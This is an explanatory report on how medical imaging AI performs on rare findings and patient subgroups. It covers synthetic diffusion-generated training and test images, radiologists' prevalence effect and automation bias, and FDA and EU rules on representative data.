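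How strongly a model encoded race was also a poor predictor of the gaps between patient groups. When Gupta and colleagues pooled only early layers of the network, the AUROC for identifying Black patients fell to 0.880, compared with 0.951 for late layers, yet the early layers produced some of the largest gaps. A model that encodes race strongly is therefore not necessarily using it as a shortcut, and removing that information may not make the model fairer. This is consistent with the latent separation hypothesis, which concerns how much a group's accuracy depends on the training mix, not how large the gaps are.

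Gupta and colleagues measured only AUROC, so they could not detect when a model ranks patients equally well in two groups but misses more disease in one of them at a shared threshold. Their eight findings were also broad, such as pneumonia and lung lesion, and they tested one model on one collection.

A collection as large as the Mayo Clinic's could be used to test models on rare findings by patient group. About 3% of the clinic's patients are Black. If the same share of its 3.1 million examinations come from Black patients, that is about 93,000 examinations, of which about 330 would show enlarged lymph nodes. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% sensitivity takes about 290 examinations with the finding per group, so 330 would be just enough if the researchers kept all of them for testing.

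## Can synthetic images fill the gap?

A generative model can produce any number of labeled images of a rare finding. Adding these images to the real training data, known as synthetic augmentation, raised accuracy by a few points in several studies. However, most of those generators were trained on hundreds or thousands of real cases, and there is much less evidence on findings with only a handful.

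### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most recent medical image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to real images, and a network learns to identify the noise:

1. The program picks a real image x₀ and a noise level t.
2. It mixes the image with random noise ε, so that x_t = √a_t × x₀ + √(1 − a_t) × ε. The number a_t falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. If a_t is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise.
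3. The network receives x_t, the noise level and a description of the image, and predicts ε.
4. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise.

The network can separate the noise from the image only if it has learned what such images usually look like. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of what the network predicts to be noise, often over hundreds of steps. Starting with different noise produces a different image. The description, which can be a disease label, a sentence or an outline, guides what the image shows.

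### Controlling one attribute at a time

In March 2026, Goyal and colleagues published a nodule generator that controls several attributes separately. All six authors work for Qure.ai, which sells software that analyses chest X-rays. They trained a network of about 680 million weights on two million unlabelled patches of chest X-rays, then fine-tuned it on patches centred on a nodule.

Each nodule patch came with a mask, a black-and-white outline that sets the nodule's size, shape and place. To generate a nodule, the program takes a patch of a real X-ray and fills in only the masked area, so the surrounding ribs and vessels stay real. The network predicts the noise both with and without the mask, and the program exaggerates the difference so that the nodule follows the outline closely:

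prediction used = prediction without mask + 4 × (prediction with mask − prediction without mask)

For the other attributes, the researchers trained small add-ons called adapters and left the main network unchanged. If W₀ is one of the network's weight matrices, an adapter changes it to

W = W₀ + α × AB

where A and B are two thin matrices and α sets the strength. One of the large matrices has about 4 million numbers, and its adapter has 147,456. A complete adapter is 0.9% of the size of the network. Each one learns only from nodules with a particular attribute, such as calcification or an irregular border.

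Radiologists grade a nodule's subtlety on a scale, so the researchers tied the adapter's strength, α, to the grade s using α = 2^(2+s). This gives an α of 8 for the nodules hardest to see and 128 for the most obvious. A developer can lower α to get fainter nodules.

Real nodules have several attributes at once, and adding two separately trained adapters together worked poorly. One attribute often dominated, and flaws appeared at the edge of the mask. The researchers therefore trained pairs of adapters jointly, with a penalty on their overlap:

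penalty = sum of the squares of all the numbers in W₁W₂ᵀ

Here W₁ and W₂ are the changes that the two adapters make to the same matrix. The penalty is zero when the input patterns that activate one adapter have no effect through the other. The paper's appendix gives a different formula, so the exact form is uncertain.

The researchers tested only pairs of attributes because, they explain, too few nodules have reliable labels for several attributes at once and many combinations are rare. The generator is therefore limited by the same shortage it is meant to relieve.

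### What synthetic nodules did for a detector

Goyal and colleagues trained a nodule detector on about 10,000 X-rays with real nodules and nearly 100,000 without, then added synthetic nodules. The table shows the detector's AUROC on JSRT (the Japanese collection whose nodules are graded by subtlety), on a sample of the NIH collection and on Qure.ai's own images.

| Training nodules | JSRT | NIH sample | Qure.ai |
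|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.971 |
| Plus 2,000 synthetic | 0.864 | 0.917 | 0.979 |
| Plus 6,000 synthetic | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.980 |
| Plus 8,000 synthetic | 0.886 | 0.934 | 0.980 |
| Plus 10,000 synthetic | 0.902 | 0.932 | 0.980 |

The gain on JSRT is the largest, but that set has only 154 images with a nodule and 93 without. The 95% interval for each AUROC on JSRT is about four points either way, although comparing two models on the same images is more precise. On the other two sets, the gains levelled off after 6,000 to 8,000 synthetic nodules.

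Some of the gain may come from having more positives. Adding 10,000 synthetic nodules raises the share of training images with a nodule from about a tenth to about a sixth. Repeating the real nodules would do the same, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. On the NIH sample, 10,000 nodules from three older image generators raised the AUROC to between 0.926 and 0.930, nearly as high as the diffusion model's 0.932. On JSRT, the older generators reached about 0.88.

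With 2,000 synthetic nodules, about 400 for each attribute, the overlap between the model's outlines and the reference outlines rose by 0.026 to 0.036 for every attribute, from about 0.27–0.29. The largest gain was for regular borders, which had the most labels to begin with, so the study does not show that the scarcer attributes gained most.

Sensitivity rose by 12% for the hardest-to-see nodules in JSRT. The dataset has 25 of these, so that is about three more nodules found.

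### Part-solid nodules on CT

*Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (Kannan, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) offers better evidence on scarce attributes because it reports results for each nodule type. The researchers, who all work for the CT scanner maker Siemens Healthineers, generated nodules inside healthy CT scans.

Diffusion models that work on compressed images tend to smooth out texture, which distinguishes a part-solid nodule from a solid or ground-glass one. Kannan and colleagues therefore gave the network each nodule's type, its outline and a histogram of the densities inside it. They also penalized the network for any mismatch between the densities of the generated and real nodules.

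The researchers trained the generator on 1,838 solid, 747 ground-glass and 365 part-solid nodules. They then generated enough ground-glass and part-solid nodules to make each type as numerous as the solid nodules, including about 1,470 synthetic part-solid ones. They trained one classifier on only the real nodules and another on both real and synthetic nodules, then tested both on 530 real nodules.

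| Type and size | AUROC, real only | AUROC, with synthetic | AUPRC, real only | AUPRC, with synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-solid, 6–10 mm | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.332 | 0.373 |
| Part-solid, 10–20 mm | 0.753 | 0.802 | 0.493 | 0.570 |
| Part-solid, 20–30 mm | 0.750 | 0.831 | 0.532 | 0.657 |
| Ground-glass, 6–10 mm | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Ground-glass, 10–20 mm | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.952 | 0.962 |
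| Ground-glass, 20–30 mm | 0.887 | 0.933 | 0.848 | 0.910 |

Classification improved most for part-solid nodules, the scarcest type, and mainly for those above 10 mm. For those of 6–10 mm, the AUPRC rose slightly but the AUROC did not. The classifier named the type of nodules that someone had already located, so the study does not show that synthetic nodules help a program find nodules.

The test set has only 65 part-solid nodules, about 22 in each size band. With so few, the chance selection of patients alone could shift each AUROC by roughly 0.1 in either direction. The paper's significance tests compare repeated training runs on the same test nodules, so they don't account for this uncertainty.

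The test nodules may also have influenced the synthetic ones. The researchers based their synthetic nodules on 390 real ones, 243 of them solid. The test set also has exactly 243 solid nodules, and the researchers do not say whether the two sets overlap. If they do, the training data included the outlines and densities of some test nodules.

Kannan and colleagues also tested the effect of removing real nodules from the classifier's training data. When they kept 10% of the real nodules and added no synthetic ones, the AUROC for part-solid nodules fell from about 0.80 to 0.64. It stayed near 0.80 when they added the full synthetic set, even with no real nodules left in the classifier's training data.

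The generator had already learned from all 365 real part-solid nodules, so this result doesn't show that synthetic images can replace real cases. A hospital with only 10% of those nodules would have to train its generator on about 37. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn from synthetic images most of what it would have learned from the real ones, which could be useful if a hospital can share a generator but not its scans.

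The researchers also used the type classifiers as a starting point for predicting cancer on nodules from Duke University. The AUROC was 0.569 without this starting point, 0.627 with the classifier trained on the uneven real data and 0.671 with the one trained on data balanced with synthetic nodules. Nodule size alone reached 0.73 on the Duke collection in the experiment by Tushar and colleagues, so the best of these classifiers was probably still a worse predictor than size.

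### Twenty annotated images

Gallée and colleagues tested far fewer labels. They took 27,379 nodule images from LIDC-IDRI but used the attribute ratings of only 20. They trained a diffusion model on those 20 and, in the best version, also on the remaining images without ratings. They then used it to generate 2,000 images with attribute labels for training a classifier that predicts the eight attributes and then malignancy.

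| Training data with attribute labels | Attributes, average accuracy | Malignancy, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 real | 80.1% | 90.9% |
| 20 real, 2,000 synthetic | 92.9% | 92.0% |
| 20 real, 2,000 synthetic (generator also used unlabelled images) | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| 19,713 real | 95.0% | 94.8% |

A classifier trained with 20 labels and synthetic images nearly matched one trained with almost 20,000 labels, but the accuracy measure makes high scores easy to get. It counts a prediction as correct if it is within one grade of the radiologists' rating. In the LIDC-IDRI ratings that Liu, Zhao and Pang tabulated, a program that gave every nodule a texture score of 4 would be correct about 94% of the time, and so would one that always answered "no calcification". The classifier trained with synthetic images scored 92.5% on texture and 90.0% on calcification. The experiment therefore provides little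 evidence that the classifier can recognise ground glass or a rare pattern of calcium.

The benefit also depended on the classifier. A second design reached 91.4% on malignancy without synthetic images and only 77–78% with them.

Increasing the number of synthetic images from 2,000 to 20,000 didn't help either. The first classifier's malignancy accuracy fell to 90.3%, slightly below its accuracy without any. The generator also produced poor images when given random combinations of attributes, so the researchers used only combinations that occur in real nodules.

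### Balancing patient groups

Generators can also make images of patients whom a collection underrepresents. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* that an early study by Ktena and colleagues (2024) found that a chest X-ray model trained only on synthetic images had an AUROC 5.2% higher than one trained on real images. The 2024 study measured fairness as the gap between groups defined by sex or race alone, on one outside collection.

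Moroianu and colleagues went further with RoentGen-v2, which generates X-rays from a sentence giving a patient's age, race and sex, followed by the conclusion of a radiology report. They trained it on about 68,000 MIMIC-CXR images. For each report, they requested an X-ray for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups. Existing classifiers checked whether each image matched the requested sex, race and age, and the program discarded 9.4% of requests after repeated failures, nearly all because the image didn't match the requested race. This left 565,154 images.

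They trained disease classifiers on the 66,000 real images alone, on a mix of real and synthetic images, or on synthetic images first and then real ones. The table shows the average AUROC across the findings.

| Test collection | Real only | Mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
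| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Pretraining on synthetic images gave the best result on every collection. It also narrowed the underdiagnosis gap, the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of sick patients the model called healthy. This gap fell from 26 to 21 points for groups defined by sex and race in MIMIC-CXR, and from 60 to 49 points for groups defined by sex and age in PadChest, a gap that is still large. But the AUROC gap between the same PadChest groups widened from 0.295 to 0.315.

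Balancing may help because it removes a shortcut. The generator made images for every group from each report, so each disease was about equally common in all the groups, and recognising a patient's race did little to help the classifier predict disease. But this method assumes that a disease looks the same in every group, and the generator was trained on only 2,452 X-rays of Asian patients, compared with 45,102 of White patients.

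Moroianu and colleagues kept each disease as common as it was in the original collection, so their study provides no direct evidence about rare findings. They suggest generating more images of rare diseases as future work.

In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested ChexGen, an image generator trained on about 960,000 X-rays with text descriptions. Adding twice as many synthetic images as real ones raised the average AUROC over 14 labels from 0.780 to 0.801. When they pretrained a classifier on synthetic images and then trained it on only 1% of the real ones, its AUROC for fractures was 0.642, which is still poor but higher than the 0.435 for a classifier pretrained on everyday photographs. The researchers say the method's value for rare conditions needs more validation.

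They also generated extra images for smaller groups until each had as many as the largest. The F1 score of the worst-performing racial group rose from 0.321 to 0.394, and the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed from 2.9 to 1.2 points. Since the worst group improved, the gap did not narrow only because the best group did worse.

### Pretraining on balanced scans, then 1% of the real ones

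In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (July 2026), Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues generated 40,000 synthetic chest CT slices, 2,000 for every combination of two sexes, five age bands and two diagnoses (COVID-19 or normal). They measured accuracy in each of the ten sex and age groups with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every prediction is right and 0 when predictions are no better than chance.

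| Training data | Average MCC over groups | MCC in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic slices, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| All real and 40,000 synthetic slices, mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices, then 585 real slices | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The order of training mattered more than the amount of data. Mixing 500 real slices into 40,000 synthetic ones worked badly, probably because the real slices had almost no influence. Pretraining on the same synthetic slices and then fine-tuning on 585 real ones tripled the MCC in the worst group compared with training on all the real data.

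Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold reduction in the real data needed. But their generator was trained on another 62,829 real slices, all labelled with sex, age and diagnosis, so the reduction applies to a hospital that receives the finished generator, not to whoever builds it. The study also didn't test a classifier pretrained directly on those slices, which might have done as well.

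The balance between age bands is also uncertain. A separate classifier identified the requested age band in only 33–37% of the synthetic slices, compared with 20% for random guessing, although the classifier may have caused some of the mismatches. COVID-19 was common in this collection, so the result may not apply to a finding with ten examples.

### Does a generator add any information?

The main objection to synthetic images is that a generator trained on a few rare cases cannot know more about the disease than those cases show. Information theory makes this exact. If D is the data that the generator learned from, S the synthetic images and θ the true range of the disease's appearances, then

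information about θ in S ≤ information about θ in D

because the generator adds only random numbers to what it took from D. Suppose all ten X-rays of free abdominal air in a collection show a wide crescent under the diaphragm. The generator can draw 10,000 wide crescents, but it has no reason to draw the thin line that other patients have.

The inequality does not rule out a benefit, because D can include much more than the rare cases. The Qure.ai generator learned from two million unlabelled patches, so it can place a nodule among ribs and vessels that do not appear with any labelled nodule. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) uses this argument and describes an adapter trained on 20 to 50 real images of a rare class, on top of a pretrained generator. It reports that classification performance varied predictably with the ratio of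 synthetic to real images.

A classifier could also learn from the unlabelled images directly, as foundation models do. Moroianu and colleagues and Ji and colleagues each compared their method with a classifier pretrained on everyday photographs, not chest X-rays, so their results do not show that generating images is better than pretraining on chest X-rays.

Another reply is that classifiers don't learn everything they could from the images they have. Radiologists know that nodules can occur in parts of the lung where the training images show none, and moving a nodule there in a synthetic image adds that information to the training data. Rotating, cropping or pasting real images can do this too, so a fair test of synthetic images has to include these simpler methods.

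Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, tested synthetic images using photographs of simulated injuries. They had 362 images of 211 people and manikins, and expanded each class to 2,000 training images with seven generative methods or ordinary distortions of the real photographs. Without any expansion, the classifiers gave every image the most common label, so nearly any method looked good by comparison. No generative method consistently beat ordinary distortion across the five tasks.

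Photographs taken at disaster exercises vary far more in angle and lighting than chest X-rays do, so generators may do better in radiology. The validation sets were also small, and the researchers did not tune each method exhaustively. The generators could still fail in the same three ways with scans.

Some generators copied their training images, and others produced images with wrong anatomy. A third failure is harder to notice because the images looked plausible, but they showed simplified, typical injuries that were easier to classify than real ones. A classifier trained on such images becomes more confident about cases it could already recognise.

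In radiology, too, adding more synthetic images seems to stop helping after a point. Gains levelled off at about twice as many synthetic as real images for ChexGen and about five times as many for RoentGen-v2. This is consistent with the synthetic images repeating a limited amount of information.

Synthetic images can also lower accuracy on some diseases while raising the average. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, generated photographs of faces to help a model recognise ten rare genetic disorders. When trained with the most synthetic images, one model became more accurate on seven disorders and less accurate on three.

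### Copies of real patients

Medical image generators can copy the images they were trained on. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites a study in which diffusion models copied 59% of a small set of angiography images and 33% of a larger set of knee MRI scans. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) cites later work by Dar and colleagues, who found that models for CT, MRI and X-ray had memorised about 37% of patients' scans. Copying is more common when the training set is small, so it is a particular risk for rare findings.

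A synthetic image that copies a training scan adds nothing new to the training data, and it can compromise a patient's privacy. Someone with access to the original scan could recognise it, and a rare disease makes the patient easier to identify.

Developers can search for copies by comparing every synthetic image with every real image that the generator used. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) does this for 38,000 synthetic CT slices and two sets of 200,000 real ones. It finds the closest real slice in two ways, by correlating the pixels of shrunken images and by using a network built to detect copies. Ibrahim and colleagues list such a check as future work.

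### Can radiologists tell the difference?

Several teams asked people to judge their images. In *Generation of Chest CT pulmonary Nodule Images by Latent Diffusion Models*, Urata, Nagao and colleagues (2026) had three radiological technologists rate real and generated nodules. In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used doctors' preferences to train a generator for X-rays, skin photographs and brain MRI, then showed experts a real image and a generated one and asked which better matched the features of a disease.

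| Study | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 3 radiologists | Majority judged 80% of synthetic nodules and 90% of real ones to be real |
| Kannan and colleagues | 1 radiologist | 66% of calls correct on cropped nodules, 56% on full scans |
| Urata and colleagues | 3 technologists | Average realism 3.47 for the better generator, 3.48 for real nodules |
| Ji and colleagues | 2 radiologists | Average match with the report 1.41 and 0.49, on a scale from −2 to 2 |
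| Li and colleagues | Experts | Preferred the synthetic image in 55% of X-ray, 85% of skin and 25% of MRI comparisons |

These tests are small. Goyal and colleagues describe 50 nodules, but the confidence intervals in their appendix correspond to 10 real and 10 synthetic ones. Raters agreed in only 20 of 30 individual votes that a synthetic nodule looked calcified, as intended. The two radiologists who rated ChexGen are among its authors, and their average ratings differ by almost one point.

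Synthetic images also need to do more than look real. Readers judge one image or pair at a time, so a copy of a real scan passes the test, and so does the thousandth picture of the same typical nodule. The 85% preference for synthetic skin images may mean that these images showed the textbook signs more clearly than real patients do. That would be close to the oversimplification that Zhang and colleagues found. Li and colleagues themselves warn that plausible images can show unsupported disease or altered anatomy.

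### Testing on synthetic patients

Some researchers propose using synthetic images to test models as well as to train them, because comparing patient groups takes hundreds of positive cases in each group and a generator can produce them quickly.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with 71,037 synthetic slices and compared the results with those from an equally large set of real ones. The patient groups ranked in the same order by MCC on both sets, a rank correlation of 1.00. For a small real test set, of the size a hospital might have, the correlation with the large real set was only 0.61. These correlations are based on only seven groups.

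The synthetic set estimated accuracy better than the small real set only where real cases were scarce. In groups with fewer than 1,500 real test slices, its MCC was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.183 for the small real set. In larger groups, it was off by 0.178, compared with 0.070.

The comparison favours the synthetic set because the generator was trained on most of the patients in the large real set. That set came from a pool in which about 72% of the slices were the generator's training data. The result shows that a generator can reproduce accuracy patterns among patients it was trained on, but not that it can predict them for other patients.

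Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on real and synthetic X-rays across groups defined by sex, race and age. They generated the synthetic X-rays from the reports of real test patients, so their method also depends on having real cases.

More synthetic images make an estimate more precise without making it more correct. Suppose a model catches 70% of real rib fractures in women over 80, but the generator draws fractures that are easier to see, and the model catches 90% of those. With 10,000 synthetic fractures, the 95% interval runs from 89.4% to 90.6%, and a reader could not tell from it that the true figure is 20 points lower. With 10 real fractures, the interval would be very wide, but it would probably include the true figure.

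The stronger argument for synthetic tests is that they help developers decide which real cases to collect. If a model's accuracy drops when a developer makes the nodules fainter or moves them behind the heart, the developer can collect real images of nodules like those.

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have built a toolkit for checking synthetic image sets before use. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual realism scores can miss impossible anatomy and gaps in coverage. Their software reports separate scores, including how much of the variety in real images the synthetic set covers, whether some patient groups lack recorded details, and the share of images that break at least one rule about anatomy. Tests on tissue slides, mammograms and head CT scans revealed biases and a lack of variety. Coverage is hardest to check for rare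 findings because the software compares synthetic images with real ones, and a team with ten real cases has little to compare against.

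## Do doctors and regulators catch these failures once a tool is in use?

A radiologist who looks at every scan can catch some of the findings a model misses. But radiologists miss more cases when a finding is rare, and they sometimes abandon a correct judgement because the model's output contradicts it. Regulators want developers to report accuracy for different kinds of patients, but none of the main rules sets a minimum number of cases.

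### Radiologists miss more when a finding is rare

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did.

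Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether this happens in a real clinic in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, under invented names, to the routine reading list of an American hospital's screening service. Half showed cancer, and half came from women who stayed free of it for at least two years. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. Nine months later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours.

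On the normal list, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). In the session where half of the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20% on the normal list to 27% in the session, but this difference was not statistically significant. The missed cancers were visible, since all six radiologists later found seven of the 15, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

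Low prevalence lowers a model's scores, and it seems to make people demand more evidence too. But a stricter threshold probably doesn't explain the whole loss of sensitivity. If the radiologists had kept the same ability to tell cancers from healthy breasts, a fall in false alarms from 27% to 20% should have lowered sensitivity by about 5 points, not 18. This estimate assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for cancers and healthy breasts. The rest of the loss could come from ending the search too early, differences between a clinic and a test session, or chance, since 15 misses in 50 gives a 95% interval of 19% to 44% for the miss rate.

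The 30% is also not a general miss rate for screening, because doctors had originally read some of the 50 mammograms as normal. Still, the experiment affects how to judge a model, since one that misses 20% of cancers would look worse than these radiologists did in the test session but better than they did in the clinic.

### Did the AI help or hurt?

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), the answer depends on the comparison chosen. The study used 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and any that either of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. The team did this first without AI and then, after six weeks, with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas.

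| Reading | Cancers caught (of 379) | Healthy women flagged (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, after consensus | 232 (61%) | 6 (2%) |
| Study, without AI, after consensus | 307 (81%) | 124 (33%) |
| Study, with AI, after consensus | 284 (75%) | 53 (14%) |
| AI alone | 261 (69%) | 15 (4%) |

The study radiologists caught 23 fewer cancers with the AI than without it, but 52 more than the original screening did. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers were on the list and became more willing to flag cases. That may not explain the whole increase, because the original readers were different people and had information the study radiologists lacked, such as each woman's biopsy history.

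The US regulator, the FDA, relies mainly on reader studies to judge AI that assists radiologists. When a study's case list is full of cancers, unaided radiologists detect a larger share of them than they do at work, so the study can understate how many more cancers they would find with the AI. They also raise more false alarms, so the study can overstate how many the AI would prevent.

Most of the drop in detection with AI was in small cancers. With AI, the study radiologists caught 119 invasive cancers up to 15 mm, down from 134, and 128 larger ones, also down from 134.

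Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also conclude that wrong advice from the AI does more harm when the signs are subtle, but their counts don't support this. The AI led the first reader to drop 29 of 100 suspicions that involved architectural distortion and 8 of 100 that involved calcification. However, 23 of the 29 women with distortion were healthy, compared with 3 of the 8 with calcification, so the first reader wrongly cleared six cancers with distortion and five with calcification. The second reader wrongly cleared four with distortion and seven with calcification.

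### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a program's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

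| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't translate directly into missed cancers, since a rating one category off counts as wrong even if the patient would still get a biopsy. The researchers also invented the suggestions, and a real product might make more or fewer errors, on different images. But a hospital using a tool that is weak on rare findings would see a similar order of events. Weeks of correct answers on common cases would build trust, and then the tool would fail on a case that the radiologist also seldom sees.

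Other experiments had similar results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes one on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed an AI system's wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. In another, on tissue slides, an AI assistant improved doctors' average accuracy but led them to make errors on the hard cases.

False alarms can mislead doctors as well. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging brain arteries on 20 scans, with and without AI marks. When the AI had marked a harmless variant, inexperienced readers called the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

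Experience protected readers fully in that study and partly in the mammography experiment. But *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study of 140 radiologists doing 15 chest X-ray tasks, found that neither years of experience, subspecialty nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted how AI would affect a radiologist's accuracy. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior staff will catch the tool's mistakes. Some doctors trust these tools too little rather than too much. The radiology societies' joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* also warns of this algorithmic aversion, in which readers reject a program's advice.

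None of these experiments specifically tested findings that were rare in the AI's training data, so the size of automation bias on such findings remains unknown.

### Does a second reader remove the cost or move it?

A radiologist and an AI program together find more nodules than either does alone only if they miss different ones. Suppose each finds 65% of ground-glass nodules. Together they would miss about 12% if their misses were unrelated, but 35% if they missed the same nodules. Some overlap is likely, because ground-glass nodules are hard for both to detect.

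In the Swedish data, at least one reader in the original screening flagged 241 of the cancers and 17 healthy women. The consensus discussion, held when two readers disagree, cleared 11 of the 17 women but also dismissed nine cancers. In the study without AI, the discussion dismissed 11 cancers and cleared only two of 126 healthy women.

Adding positive cases to the reading list doesn't solve the problem either. In the simulated screening task in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers inserted fake cancers as an alternative to double reading. Participants found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and participants became no better at distinguishing images with targets from those without.

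Using AI to sort the reading list could make the cancers it misses harder to catch. Suppose 10,000 mammograms include 30 cancers, and a program puts 1,000 of them, including 27 of the cancers, on a priority list. The other 9,000 now include three cancers, or one in 3,000. If the prevalence effect continues at such low rates, radiologists will be least likely to find the cancers that the program missed. A second reader or a sorting program therefore mostly shifts the burden to the radiologists who read and discuss the extra cases, the healthy women they recall, or patients whose disease looks unusual.

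### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what companies should submit before they sell an AI device. It warns that good results in some subgroups can hide poor results in others. The subgroups to analyse include sex, age, race, ethnicity, "disease variables", hospital and make of equipment. Companies should also describe the severity and subtypes of disease in their data. The draft therefore covers attributes of the finding as well as demographic groups, but leaves the choice of attributes to the company.

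It sets no minimum number of cases. A company that claims a particular accuracy for a subgroup needs enough patients to support the claim statistically. Without such a claim, it should try to include "reasonable numbers". Ten part-solid nodules might pass as reasonable, although ten cases are far too few to estimate sensitivity reliably.

Other recommendations would expose weaknesses on rare findings. Test scans should generally come from different hospitals than the training scans, and the FDA suggests that at least three American sites may be appropriate. Companies should also check the scans their software rejects as poor quality, because some may just be difficult cases. Suppose a tool rejects 5 of 20 scans with faint nodules and finds the nodule in 13 of the other 15. Its sensitivity is 87% if the rejected scans are excluded, but 65% if they count as misses.

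The recommendations are not binding. A company without demographic data can explain why the data are missing and how it has controlled the risk, so a device could reach the market without separate results by sex, age or race.

The FDA has been slow to finish the document. In early 2026, it had the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, below the higher-priority A-list. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Separately, in August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for views on testing them before sale and monitoring them afterwards.

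According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, two American trade associations have asked for the draft's recommendations to differ by type of device, because it focuses on complex AI and doesn't address simpler systems. This is a fair point about paperwork, but simple programs can also fail on rare subtypes.

### Europe's requirement for representative data

The European Union's AI Act treats most AI medical devices as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the tool's intended purpose. The article refers to the people and setting the tool is intended for, but it does not mention attributes of a finding or specify a number of cases. A regulator could still argue that a test set without ground-glass nodules is not sufficiently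 representative for a lung nodule detector.

The requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the start date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that made the change, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will assess products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, also describes a grace period for systems already on the market.

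The European Commission may also narrow the requirement before it takes effect. Steptoe, also a law firm, explains that the Commission can limit several articles of the Act, including Article 10, for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. It must decide on these limits by 2 August 2027. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, objects in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that medical devices received no exemption and argues for a single set of rules under the existing device laws. Patients could lose protection if the Commission accepts general safety testing as equivalent to a specific duty to use representative data.

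The 2026 regulation could help hospitals check whether a tool makes more errors for some groups of patients. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The regulation extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, under strict safeguards and only where necessary.

### Voluntary standards

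Alderman, Palmer and colleagues present the 29 STANDING Together recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024). The recommendations draw on comments from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Eighteen cover what people who build datasets should document, such as missing groups, synthetic data and labels likely to be biased. The other 11 are for people who use the data to build or test AI. These users should name in advance the groups that might be at risk, report results for each with a measure of uncertainty, and then search for unexpected gaps in other groups.

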